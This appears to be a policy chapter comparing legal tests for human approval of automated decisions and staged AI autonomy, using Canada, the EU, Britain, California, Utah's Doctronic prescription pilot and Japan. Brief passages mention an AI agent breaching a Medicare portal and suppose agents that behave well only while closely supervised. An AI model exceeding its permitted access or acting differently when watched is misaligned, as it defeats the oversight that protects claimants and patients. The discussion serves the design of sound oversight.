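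A rule fixed in advance stops a manager from dropping human checks in a busy month. But its drafters must choose a feature of the decision that an office can recognise beforehand and that indicates reasonably well how risky the decision is. Lawmakers have chosen very different features, so one country may allow full automation of a claim that another reserves for an official.

In the rent-support example, the claimant's husband left in March but is still on her tenancy record. She explains this in a letter attached to the form, but the software relies on the record, adds his wages to hers and drafts a refusal.

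### How serious a mistake would be

Canada's federal government requires a human to make the final decision when the likely effects are more serious. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds most federal departments, sorts their systems into four impact levels. The effects of decisions tend to range from "reversible and brief" at level I to "irreversible and perpetual" at level IV. In the directive's 2023 text, decisions at levels I and II "may be rendered without direct human involvement", but at levels III and IV the final decision "must be made by a human".

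Canada's government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its earlier draft of the changes, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the line between levels II and III. The draft also required that people be able to override the system at the lower levels, and that departments record overrides and complaints. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper published in November, still describes the top two levels as requiring a final human decision.

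A department finds a system's level by filling in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. A risk score above half the maximum puts the system in level III or IV. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points may take 15% off the risk score.

If the rent-support system scores 90 points, which is 53% of the maximum, an official must decide every claim. If the department then documents enough safeguards to earn 62 of the 77 points available for them, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the software may refuse the woman's claim without an official. Some of those safeguards, such as an audit trail and a working appeal process, could easily be worth more to her than having an official decide her claim. But most of the points are for having procedures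 in place, which doesn't show that the software is accurate.

Other features of the scoring are harder to defend. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score, so a department that never looked into a risk can rate lower than one that looked and found it. Questions about data carry up to 55 points and questions about impact up to 52, so the level depends on more than the harm a decision can do. The level also applies to the whole system, so a claim for a $40 top-up and a claim from a family about to lose its home go through the same software under the same rule unless the department separates them.

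Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, whose second edition dates from 2020, is voluntary and much looser. It offers a four-box grid that plots the probability of harm against its severity. An organisation places its decision in one of the boxes, then chooses whether to have a person in the loop, supervising, or out of the loop. In the framework's example, an online shop recommends food products. A bad recommendation does little damage because the customer still decides what to buy, so the shop can make recommendations without human oversight.

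The woman's claim is harder to classify. A wrong refusal is fairly unlikely but could be severe, and the framework leaves the organisation to decide how much human involvement that combination requires. It advises organisations to consider whether they can reverse the harm and whether a person could realistically take part. In high-speed trading, for example, nobody can approve each order. Singapore published separate guidance for AI agents in 2026.

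The grid accounts for expected harm, which is the probability of an error times its severity, but not for the chance that a reviewer corrects the error. The earlier condition for when review is worthwhile includes all three. An office could put the rent claim in the highest-risk box, have an official review every draft and still gain little if she catches only one error in seven.

### Whether the law leaves room for judgement

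Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may fully automate a decision if another law permits it and the decision involves neither *Ermessen* nor *Beurteilungsspielraum*. *Ermessen* is discretion over what to do once the facts are settled, such as whether to waive a repayment. *Beurteilungsspielraum* is a margin of assessment that the courts leave to the authority, for example when examiners grade a paper.

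Finland amended its own Administrative Procedure Act along similar lines, effective May 2023. A Finnish authority may automate a decision if it has judged in advance that nothing in the matter calls for case-by-case consideration. The software must follow processing rules that a person wrote beforehand, which excludes systems that have learned their own rules from data. People who receive an automated decision must also be able to request reconsideration free of charge.

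The two laws treat the woman's claim differently. Fixed rules set the amount of rent support, so nobody has discretion over it. German courts usually treat a question such as who belongs to a household as having one right answer, so the wording of section 35a would not prevent software from answering it. In practice, however, German rent support comes under the social code, which allows full automation when there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The code also requires the office to consider relevant facts that a claimant reports and the automatic process would miss, such as those in her letter.

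In Finland, the conflict between the record and the letter would itself need consideration. An official could settle whether the husband has left, and the software could then calculate the award and send it.

Ordinary programs have applied mechanical rules for decades. Current AI can also read a letter, notice that it contradicts the record, judge which is more likely to be right and recognise that the case is unusual. All of these require judgement, and the more a decision depends on them, the less likely it is to pass the Finnish test. Germany's Section 35a is somewhat more open, since resolving an uncertain fact is not the same as exercising legal discretion, but it still excludes decisions in which an official has to weigh one consideration against another. Better models don't change the result in either country, because the law looks at the type of decision rather than the system's abilities.

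Two good reasons support such a test. Legislators leave discretion to officials so that someone accountable can respond to circumstances nobody foresaw. A model trained on past decisions would turn the habits of past officials into a policy that no one had adopted. A program that applies mechanical rules is also much easier to verify, because engineers can run thousands of invented claims through it and compare each result with the statute, without waiting for 30,000 real claims to show a low error rate.

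A decision that leaves no room for judgement can still ruin someone. In the Dutch childcare scandal, the all-or-nothing rule left officials little say over how much a family had to repay. A test based on discretion would have allowed that calculation to be fully automated. Robodebt's unlawful averaging was also simple arithmetic, so a rule against automated judgement would not have stopped it. The test would have worked better in Michigan, because a finding of fraud depends on what the claimant knew and intended.

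### Whether the decision goes against the person

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, governs how health insurers use AI to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. Software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues must make that decision, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The ban does not rule out software that speeds up approvals.

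A benefit office with the same rule could let software send out awards but would have to pass every draft refusal to an official. The woman's draft refusal would reach someone who could read her letter and phone her. Based on the earlier figures, the office could still handle up to ten times as many claims as before.

The main argument for letting software grant claims but not refuse them is that a wrong refusal falls entirely on one person, who may not have the money or energy to fight it, while a wrong award of the same size is a small loss to a large fund. Applicants who get what they asked for are also unlikely to feel that they were owed a hearing. And when a claim is uncertain, the software can pass it to a human instead of having to grant or refuse it.

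Wrong approvals can be expensive even when every applicant is content. Suppose an office receives 100,000 claims and its software approves 70,000 of them. If 3% of those approvals are wrong, at $2,000 each, the office loses $4.2 million. Having officials review all 70,000 at $15 each would cost about $1.05 million. If they caught 60% of the errors, they would save $2.52 million, so the office should review its approvals as well as its denials.

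Fraud makes the problem worse, because an applicant can submit many slightly different claims and learn which ones pass. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that fraud in unemployment insurance during the pandemic had cost between $100 billion and $135 billion. The estimate shows how much a programme can lose when it favours speed in granting claims. It doesn't measure what AI would do, because the states, many with outdated systems, were rushing to pay an unusually large number of claims.

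Wrong approvals can also harm honest claimants. An office that overpays someone for two years may demand the money back after she has spent it on rent. In medicine, a wrong approval can lead to an operation that has no benefit and some risk. When supply is fixed, granting cannot be separated from refusing. If a council has 50 flats and 400 applicants, giving a flat to one family means refusing it to the others, so a rule that reserves refusals for people would have to reserve grants as well.

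A licensed clinician can also deny care without considering the patient's case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. SB 1120's requirement to consider the patient's own history should rule out such speed, but someone has to obtain the timing records to prove a breach. The rule also covers only medical necessity, so it doesn't apply when an insurer rejects a request because a form is incomplete or the policy excludes the treatment.

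### Whether the decision has legal effects

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the automated decision is necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that a contract could justify full automation even where a human could have made the decision.

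A refusal of rent support has legal effects, so software may issue it alone only if the woman's country has passed a law authorising automated benefit decisions. In that case, she relies on the safeguards in that law. Without such a law, the office needs a person to take a real part in the decision.

The central difficulty with the word "solely" is how real the human's part must be. European guidelines state that an organisation cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement", as the Dutch data protection authority noted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). Under the authority's July 2025 guidance, reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. An official who reads only the draft would not meet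 that standard, however long she spent on it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in the SCHUFA case on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had given an applicant a low score, and a lender then refused her a loan. The agency argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's protection, because the agency would owe her nothing under the article and the lender, though it might have duties to her, would not know how the score was calculated.

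The same reasoning could apply to a contractor who supplies risk scores to a benefit office. It makes a token signature much less useful, since the court looked at what usually happens after a low score, not at whose name is on the letter. But "strongly" has no threshold, and people will usually agree with accurate software whether or not they check its output. The test therefore seems more likely to cover a good system that people sensibly follow than a bad one that they often overrule.

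Governments, like credit agencies, can describe a tool as doing less than it does. The British Home Office used software to sort visa applications into streams and maintained that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", as *When is a decision automated?* recounts. The department withdrew the tool in August 2020 during a legal challenge, so no court ruled on whether sorting amounted to deciding.

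### Whether the person can challenge it afterwards

In Britain, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the inherited Article 22 with four new articles, which have applied in full since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now let software make most kinds of significant decision alone, but it must tell the person affected about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

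Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health information. If the woman's claim includes a disability supplement, the office needs either her explicit consent or a basis in law or contract together with a substantial public interest. Without the supplement, the software could refuse her claim today, and she would have to ask for an official to review it. The official would read her letter and presumably reverse the decision, but perhaps weeks after her rent was due.

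The right to human review only helps people who use it. If 1,000 claimants are wrongly refused, 200 contest the decision and reviewers correct 60% of those, the office corrects only 120 of its 1,000 errors. A letter that lists whose income the software counted would do a lot to raise the number who contest, because the woman would see at once that it had included her husband's wages. A letter that gives only the total might not. The Act sets no deadline for the human review, although ministers can add one by regulation.

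Ministers can also define "meaningful human involvement" by regulation, if both Houses of Parliament approve. The definition matters because the new safeguards apply only to decisions without such involvement. While the bill was still before Parliament, Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* objected that a government could use this power to waive restrictions where a human in the loop undermined performance. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that, in draft guidance, the British data protection regulator says rubber-stamping an algorithm's recommendation is not enough.

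The Act uses a much weaker standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the decision. On that wording, a decision would not count as entirely automated if an official had five seconds to reject it by pressing a button.

### Whether anyone can step in

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets design requirements for high-risk systems rather than specifying which decisions a machine may take. Companies that supply these systems, which include software for deciding who is eligible for public benefits, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

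Under the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" any output and halt the system safely. Suppliers must enable them to stay aware of automation bias. All of this must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

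An official can have the power to reverse any decision without reading every decision. The article requires separate confirmation for only one kind of system, software that identifies people remotely from a face or another physical trait. The organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. If the drafters had wanted a person to approve every output of every high-risk system, they could have extended the requirement to all of them.

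The software in the benefit office could therefore send the woman her refusal and still satisfy Article 14, provided an official was watching the system and could reverse the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply, and could forbid the automated refusal. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, notes that the two laws and Britain's version of the GDPR all distinguish tools that decide from tools that assist, but use different thresholds. It adds that the British regulator found employers who believed they were using "decision support" when the software was deciding by itself.

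Article 14 does not yet bind the benefit office. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, including benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards, which companies need in order to work out how to comply. The wording of Article 14 did not change.

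The AI Act's human oversight requirement may be hard to enforce when it does apply. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts the duty to address over-reliance mainly on suppliers, although the way an organisation uses the software also contributes to over-reliance. A supplier can add a warning to the screen, but it can't stop a manager from expecting 400 signatures a day. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, finds that both laws neglect the quality of human oversight.

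### Comparing the tests

| Test | What it prevents | What it lets through | How a nominal signature meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness (Canada; Singapore's is voluntary) | Automatic decisions by systems rated high-impact | A grave case inside a low-rated system | An official signs each draft at levels III and IV |
| Judgement (Germany, Finland) | Software using discretion that the law gave to officials | Harsh rules applied mechanically | An official signs the AI's view on the points that need judgement |
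| Direction (SB 1120) | Refusals of necessary care with no clinician behind them | Wrong approvals, and refusals on other grounds | A clinician signs refusals in bulk |
| Legal effect (GDPR) | Significant automatic decisions with no basis in law, contract or consent | Errors in the automation that a statute authorises | An official appears to decide, so the article seems not to apply |
| Recourse (Britain) | Automatic decisions that nobody can challenge | Wrong refusals that nobody does challenge | An official appears to decide, so the office seems to owe no safeguards |
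| Ability to intervene (AI Act) | High-risk systems that people can't understand, override or stop | Individual decisions that no one has read | A named overseer never intervenes |

An official who signs decisions without reading the drafts weakens the protection of some of these rules more than others. In Canada, a department gains very little by adding such an official, because the signature satisfies only one of its duties. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the directive covers software that recommends approving or denying a benefit, even if an officer makes the final decision. The department must still assess the system, test it for bias and tell applicants how to appeal.

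Under the GDPR and the British Act, the same official's involvement can exempt the decision from the rule. If the regulator accepts that this involvement was meaningful, the woman loses the specific right to have a person intervene. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in Britain, notes that other laws will often still require review and transparency. Even so, an office that wants fewer obligations has a reason to exaggerate what its staff do. Lawmakers could remove that incentive by giving claimants an explanation and an appeal to a person whether or not someone signed the original decision.

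Stricter definitions of involvement help only if someone checks whether reviewers meet them in practice. A regulator could ask how long reviewers spend, what they can see besides the draft and how many planted errors they catch. None of the rules in the table sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The Finnish test is the hardest to satisfy on paper alone because it depends on the contents of the claim. However, the authority applies the test itself and may classify too many claims as mechanical.

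Since the tests guard against different harms, an office could combine them. It might let software send an award when the evidence is consistent, have officials decide every refusal and every claim with conflicting evidence, and let any claimant ask for a person afterwards. The woman's claim would reach an official on both counts. Each condition reduces the labour saved. If 30% of claims are refusals and an independent 15% contain conflicting evidence, officials would handle about 40% of all claims. At ten minutes each, the office could decide at most roughly 7.4 times as many claims as before, compared with ten times if officials handled only refusals. The limit would be lower still if the conflicting claims took longer.

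Even the combined rule would apply the same way to good and bad software. An office could cut its system's error rate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5,000 and still have to send the same claims to an official. It could also replace the system with a worse one and keep issuing the same awards automatically.

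## Granting autonomy in stages on a measured record

Under staged autonomy, an office reduces human approval step by step as a system builds a measured record of good results, and restores it if the results worsen. Checking can therefore decrease as the software improves, which a rule based only on the type of decision does not allow.

### The procedure

The office first writes down which claims the software may decide, which records it may open, which actions it may take and what counts as an error. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) calls such limits on an AI agent a "behavioral envelope". Its specification also marks the points where an agent must pause for a person. Separate software enforces the specification, so the limits do not depend on the agent restricting itself.

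The office then moves through four stages. In the table, it receives 12,500 claims a week and the software escalates a fifth of them. Deciding a claim takes 30 minutes, reading a draft takes 10, and each official works 40 hours a week.

| Stage | What officials do | Officials needed | Grounds for moving forward | Grounds for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Side by side | Decide every claim without seeing the AI's draft | 156 | The AI's error rate is below a set target | None: this is the start |
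| 2. Approve every case | Decide escalated claims and approve all other drafts | 73 | Few drafts need correcting, and officials catch planted errors | Draft errors exceed the target |
| 3. Approve escalated cases | Decide escalated claims and read the rest after they go out | 73 | A set number of decisions go out without a serious error | One serious error, or too many small ones |
| 4. Check samples | Decide escalated claims and check 5% of the rest afterwards | 33 | None: this is the last stage | Errors in the sample exceed a set number, or the model or the law changes |

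Stage 1 saves no labour, but it gives the office the most trustworthy evidence because officials judge each claim before seeing anything that could anchor them. At stage 2, an official who signs everything gives the software a perfect record, even if some of its decisions are wrong. Stage 3 needs as many officials as stage 2 because they still read every decision, but most claimants no longer wait for an official. The next large saving in labour comes only at stage 4.

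### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a version of this procedure with the company Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions. State law normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend such a rule for one company for up to 12 months, if the agency responsible for the rule agrees. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The service opened in January 2026.

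Doctronic argued in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and that doctors often renew routine prescriptions without speaking to the patient. In *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. Patients also stop taking medicines for reasons other than an expired prescription.

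A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a national prescription database and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks why she takes the medicine and whether it works, and about any side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. If it finds no reason to refuse, it orders a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. The renewal costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

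The software must escalate any case that is complex, contains conflicting information or falls outside clinical guidelines. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an order came from AI and can refer it to a doctor. After a limited number of renewals, the patient needs an in-person or remote appointment.

The original list had 192 medicines, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. The state later removed butalbital, a headache medicine, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The AI may not renew controlled substances, start a new medicine or change a dose.

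The agreement sets out three phases:

- Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it.
- They review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the software has sent it.
- From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

With 192 medicines, 250 patients averages little more than one per medicine. Under the 3/n limit, 250 renewals without an error would only rule out an error rate above about 1.2%. The state has since changed the first threshold to 250 renewals within each group of medicines. If the groups match the nine classes in the original list, doctors will have to review 2,250 renewals in advance. The office must also approve each move to the second phase.

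The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't set a pass mark. In Utah's newer pilots for AI that assesses and treats patients, a company must show at least 95% agreement, with no missed safety stops across hundreds of cases, before doctors can switch to reviewing afterwards.

Doctronic's pilot also had no side-by-side stage. In its proposal, the company cited a study, co-written by its founders, of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from judging whether a long-standing medicine is still suitable.

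### Results and objections

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report on how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm it learns a renewal has caused. A patient who goes to hospital with side effects may never tell Doctronic, so the absence of reported harm is weak evidence of safety.

After about three months, nobody had reported a serious incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its doctors and the AI as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the system might exploit. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

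ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that, in early data, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. But later state data, obtained by journalists and summarised by Nonalgorithmic, show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests patients made from January to September. The request count may include people who gave up or failed the identity check. If only completed renewals count towards the threshold of 250 per group, at most two groups can have reached it by September.

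Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians have begun reviewing the results for the state. They flagged 13 renewals in which both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI over safety. If the AI completed all 13, they make up more than 2% of its completed renewals. That is compatible with 97% agreement, so an average agreement rate is a poor pass mark because it doesn't measure how dangerous the other 3% are to patients.

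Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board's chair said he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from the news (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The state refused in April because a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good answer for the first phase, but the board was also worried about what would come after it. The board is only advisory, though it now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office.

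The board's chair, family physician Alan Smith, also questioned how routine renewals are. "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now," he told the Associated Press, speaking for himself. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for thyroid disease, require blood tests for safe use. The software asks patients whether they have had the tests, but they may not know the results. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine found no public evidence that the software has access to the results, and noted that its rules cannot escalate a case based on data it does not have.

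Access to health records would reduce this problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered making access a condition in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), and compared the advantages with the information doctors routinely have when they renew a prescription. The comparison matters because a doctor who renews without opening the file may miss the same abnormal result.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants AI to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, though he does not oppose AI prescribing. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) is more favourable, describing the safeguards as meaningful and the pilot as a measured step. Doctronic's executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether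 they had sought permission from the Food and Drug Administration.

It is unclear how easily a patient harmed by a renewal could get compensation. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that the state requires malpractice insurance that covers AI, or self-insurance, and that Doctronic says it has such a policy. But the company's terms cap damages and require individual arbitration, according to Nonalgorithmic. The state says participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability. Michelle Mello of Stanford considers the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget.

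Every renewal also names a licensed doctor as the prescriber. The state has agreed not to discipline that doctor merely for being named and relying on the AI, as long as she has no direct contact with the patient. This makes the doctor's licence a weaker safeguard than it appears, although the patient can still sue.

### Actions that should stop for a person

A renewal service does one narrow job, but an AI agent may take many kinds of action, each needing its own level of approval. In May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety. A companion report to the resulting document, the 2026 Singapore Consensus, lists ten principles for managing agents. According to Principle 10, approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions. Under this principle, people instead decide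 at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. If an agent proves reliable, people can relax the approval requirements.

In the benefit office, the three factors could work as follows:

- **Risk:** the agent may sort incoming letters alone, but it stops before refusing rent support to a family facing eviction.
- **Reversibility:** it may move a file to an archive, but it stops before permanently deleting one.
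- **Sensitivity:** it may tell a landlord the office's opening hours, but it stops before sending him a claimant's medical report.

"Impossible" is too strong for an agent that takes only a few actions a day, and the principle does not say how much evidence of reliability is enough. It also needs thresholds for which irreversible actions should stop the agent. Sending an email is irreversible, so a rule that covered every irreversible action would stop the agent before every email reply.

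Singapore's government published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI the same year. It asks organisations to define checkpoints for human approval and lists four kinds of trigger: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set. Including unusual behaviour is useful because nobody can list in advance every harmful action an agent might take, such as the OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare portal.

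The office should keep a separate record for each kind of action, because five thousand correct changes of address are very little evidence that an agent can safely delete files. The office should also limit totals, since an agent that needs approval for any payment above $1,000 could otherwise make two payments of $900 without approval.

### What a sample can find

Suppose the software issues 10,000 decisions a week on its own and 1% of them are wrong. An office that checks a random 5% reads 500 decisions and finds about 5 of the 100 errors, if its checkers miss nothing. The other 95 stand unless someone appeals, which could leave nearly 5,000 people a year with a wrong decision.

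The sample is far better at revealing a trend. At a steady 1% error rate, the weekly count will almost always be between 1 and 10, so the office could set an alarm at 11. It would go off falsely about once every year and a half. If the error rate doubled, the alarm would have about a 42% chance of going off each week. On average, the office would notice after two or three weeks, by which time the software would have issued about 240 more wrong decisions than usual.

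Because software repeats its mistakes, finding one error in the sample can also help people outside it. If someone can identify the cause, the office can search the other 9,500 decisions for the same fault and correct those affected.

Random checks offer little protection against rare, severe errors. If 10 of the 10,000 decisions could lead to an eviction, the sample would include one of them about every two weeks. Officials could instead read all ten in less than two hours, before they take effect.

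The office can also check riskier decisions more often. If half the errors fall in an identifiable tenth of decisions, 500 checks in that tenth would find 25 errors, but the office would learn nothing about the other nine-tenths. Dividing the checks equally between the risky tenth and a random sample of all decisions would find about 15 errors and still provide an estimate of the overall rate.

Reviewing a fixed percentage of decisions can reveal little when there are few decisions. Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 67 renewals a month between January and September, so a monthly sample of 5% to 10% would contain at most seven. At a 1% error rate, reviewers would find an error about once every 15 months at best. Utah could avoid this by also setting a minimum number of checks.

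### Whether the record stays reliable

A software update can make the record out of date. Utah's thresholds count patients or renewals regardless of which version of the software handled them. The benefit office could run the old and new versions on the same claims and have officials read only those where the results differ. If they differ on 2% of 10,000 claims, reading those 200 takes about 33 hours. This would not reveal errors that both versions make, so the office would still need its random sample. It would also need a contract requiring the supplier to announce every update.

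An agent's record under close supervision may not predict how it behaves with less supervision. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus does not address agents that pursue harmful goals while working as engineered. Such an agent might behave well as long as a person approves every action. Unannounced checks on live decisions make harmful goals harder to hide, but the checks happen after the action, which is a reason to keep requiring approval for irreversible actions even when an agent's record is excellent.

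The company may also control the evidence. Doctronic's own doctors review the AI's renewals, and the company benefits when they agree with the AI. An independent audit would be more convincing, especially if the auditor's doctors judged each request before seeing the AI's answer. For its newer treatment pilots, Utah requires two independent doctors to approve each prescription at first, and has outside organisations examine the decision logs. An audit can still mislead if it covers only selected logs, so a regulator needs access to all of them.

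Pressure to relax approval requirements is usually stronger than pressure to restore them, because the savings appear in the next budget while the harm may take months to surface. Doctronic expected in July to move soon to fully automated renewals, according to Perrone. Mello warns that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone first envisioned. Utah has since approved pilots by four other companies, two of which let AI assess and treat patients. But regulators can resist the pressure, as Utah did when it tightened Doctronic's first threshold and shortened its list of medicines.

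With automatic suspension, no manager has to admit that the software has got worse. In Utah's newer treatment pilots, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the report triggers an immediate return to full review by doctors. This works only if the company notices and reports the event, so a regulator could also tie suspension to the results of an independent sample.

Suspension also requires people who can take the work back. At stage 4 the benefit office employs 33 officials, but a return to stage 2 would require 73. The 33 could process less than half of each week's claims, and a manager who foresaw that backlog would be reluctant to set a sensitive alarm. The office could limit the problem by restoring approval only for the kind of claim that went wrong, or by keeping trained staff in other departments on call. Utah has an easier fallback, because patients who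 can get an appointment can still ask a doctor to renew a prescription.

To keep officials in practice, the office could have them decide 500 randomly chosen claims a week without seeing the AI's draft. This would take 250 hours, or about six officials' time, compared with 83 hours for reading 500 decisions. It would also give the office a continuing record of how the software's decisions compare with independent human judgement.

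## Japan's review of rules that require a person

Japan's government treats human decision requirements largely as a labour problem. The draft of its July 2026 digital reform summary projects that the working-age population will shrink by about a quarter between 2022 and 2050. That month the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, cited rapid population decline when he announced a new council to adapt the country's rules to AI, in remarks published by the Prime Minister's Office. The council took over from an earlier effort to remove rules that required people to be on site for checks that technology could do.

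### The earlier review of "analogue" rules

In November 2021 the government set up a commission to find what it called analogue rules, which assumed that documents were on paper or that a person was physically present. Some required an inspector to examine a structure by eye or a qualified manager to stay at one site. Others required trainees to attend a course in person, or members of the public to visit an office to read a register. The commission counted about 10,000 such clauses, and in 2023 Parliament amended a batch of laws to remove some of them.

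The commission distinguished three phases for inspections. In the first, a person goes and looks. In the second, a camera or drone collects pictures and a person assesses them from elsewhere. In the third, software assesses the pictures too. Moving from the first phase to the second removes the need to travel while a person still makes the judgement, so a ministry could make that change without deciding how far to trust AI.

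About 99% of the necessary national revisions are complete, according to Digital Agency papers summarised by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026). The papers give the example of a city that checks which crops farmers have planted. With satellite images and AI, it needed about 40 people instead of 300, and 320 hours of work instead of 2,100. Each of the 300 had spent about seven hours on the task, so the change spared some 260 people a day's fieldwork. The 1,780 hours saved are roughly what one full-time employee works in a year. This helps a short-staffed city hall but is small compared with the shortages the government hopes AI will relieve.

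The 99% figure also measures changes to rules, which do not by themselves change how people work. Inspectors may keep climbing ladders after a ministry permits drones. *デジタル行財政改革取りまとめ2026 概要* (デジタル行財政改革会議, 2026), a July 2026 summary from the council then in charge, listed two remaining tasks: encouraging organisations to use the technology and getting local governments to revise their own ordinances.

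### From the June draft to the July plan

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (May 2026) proposed changing the question from "What Can AI Do?" to "What Can Only Humans Do?". The government answered in its second AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet adopted on 14 July.

The Cabinet Office's June draft, *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), and adopted text, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), both state that people should use AI to solve problems "while retaining responsibility" for decision-making. A footnote in both defines the human in the loop, the human on the loop and the "human in the lead", who controls AI as a tool and keeps the initiative. It presents all three as ideas under discussion, without adopting any. Under the plan, a person can therefore be responsible for a decision without having approved it beforehand.

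In English, the draft refers to "responsibility for judgment" and the adopted plan to "accountability for decisions". The new wording is probably only a translator's choice, because the Japanese text that went to the government's AI headquarters in July still has 判断責任, which means responsibility for judgment.

The adopted plan strengthens the process for changing the law. The draft left the review to the existing Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council, but the adopted plan reorganises that council and adds a team in the Cabinet Secretariat to coordinate the ministries. This could matter a great deal for licensing rules, because a ministry that oversees one profession has little reason to loosen its rules to relieve a shortage that other ministries worry about.

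The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained in June that the government had allowed less than a week for public comments on the draft, and asked for about a month.

### Rules about results instead of methods

On 29 June, in an opinion on regulation in the AI era, seven members of the government's Regulatory Reform Council recommended moving from detailed specifications to performance rules (Ochiai, Nakamuro and colleagues, 2026). Performance rules set a required result and leave the method largely open.

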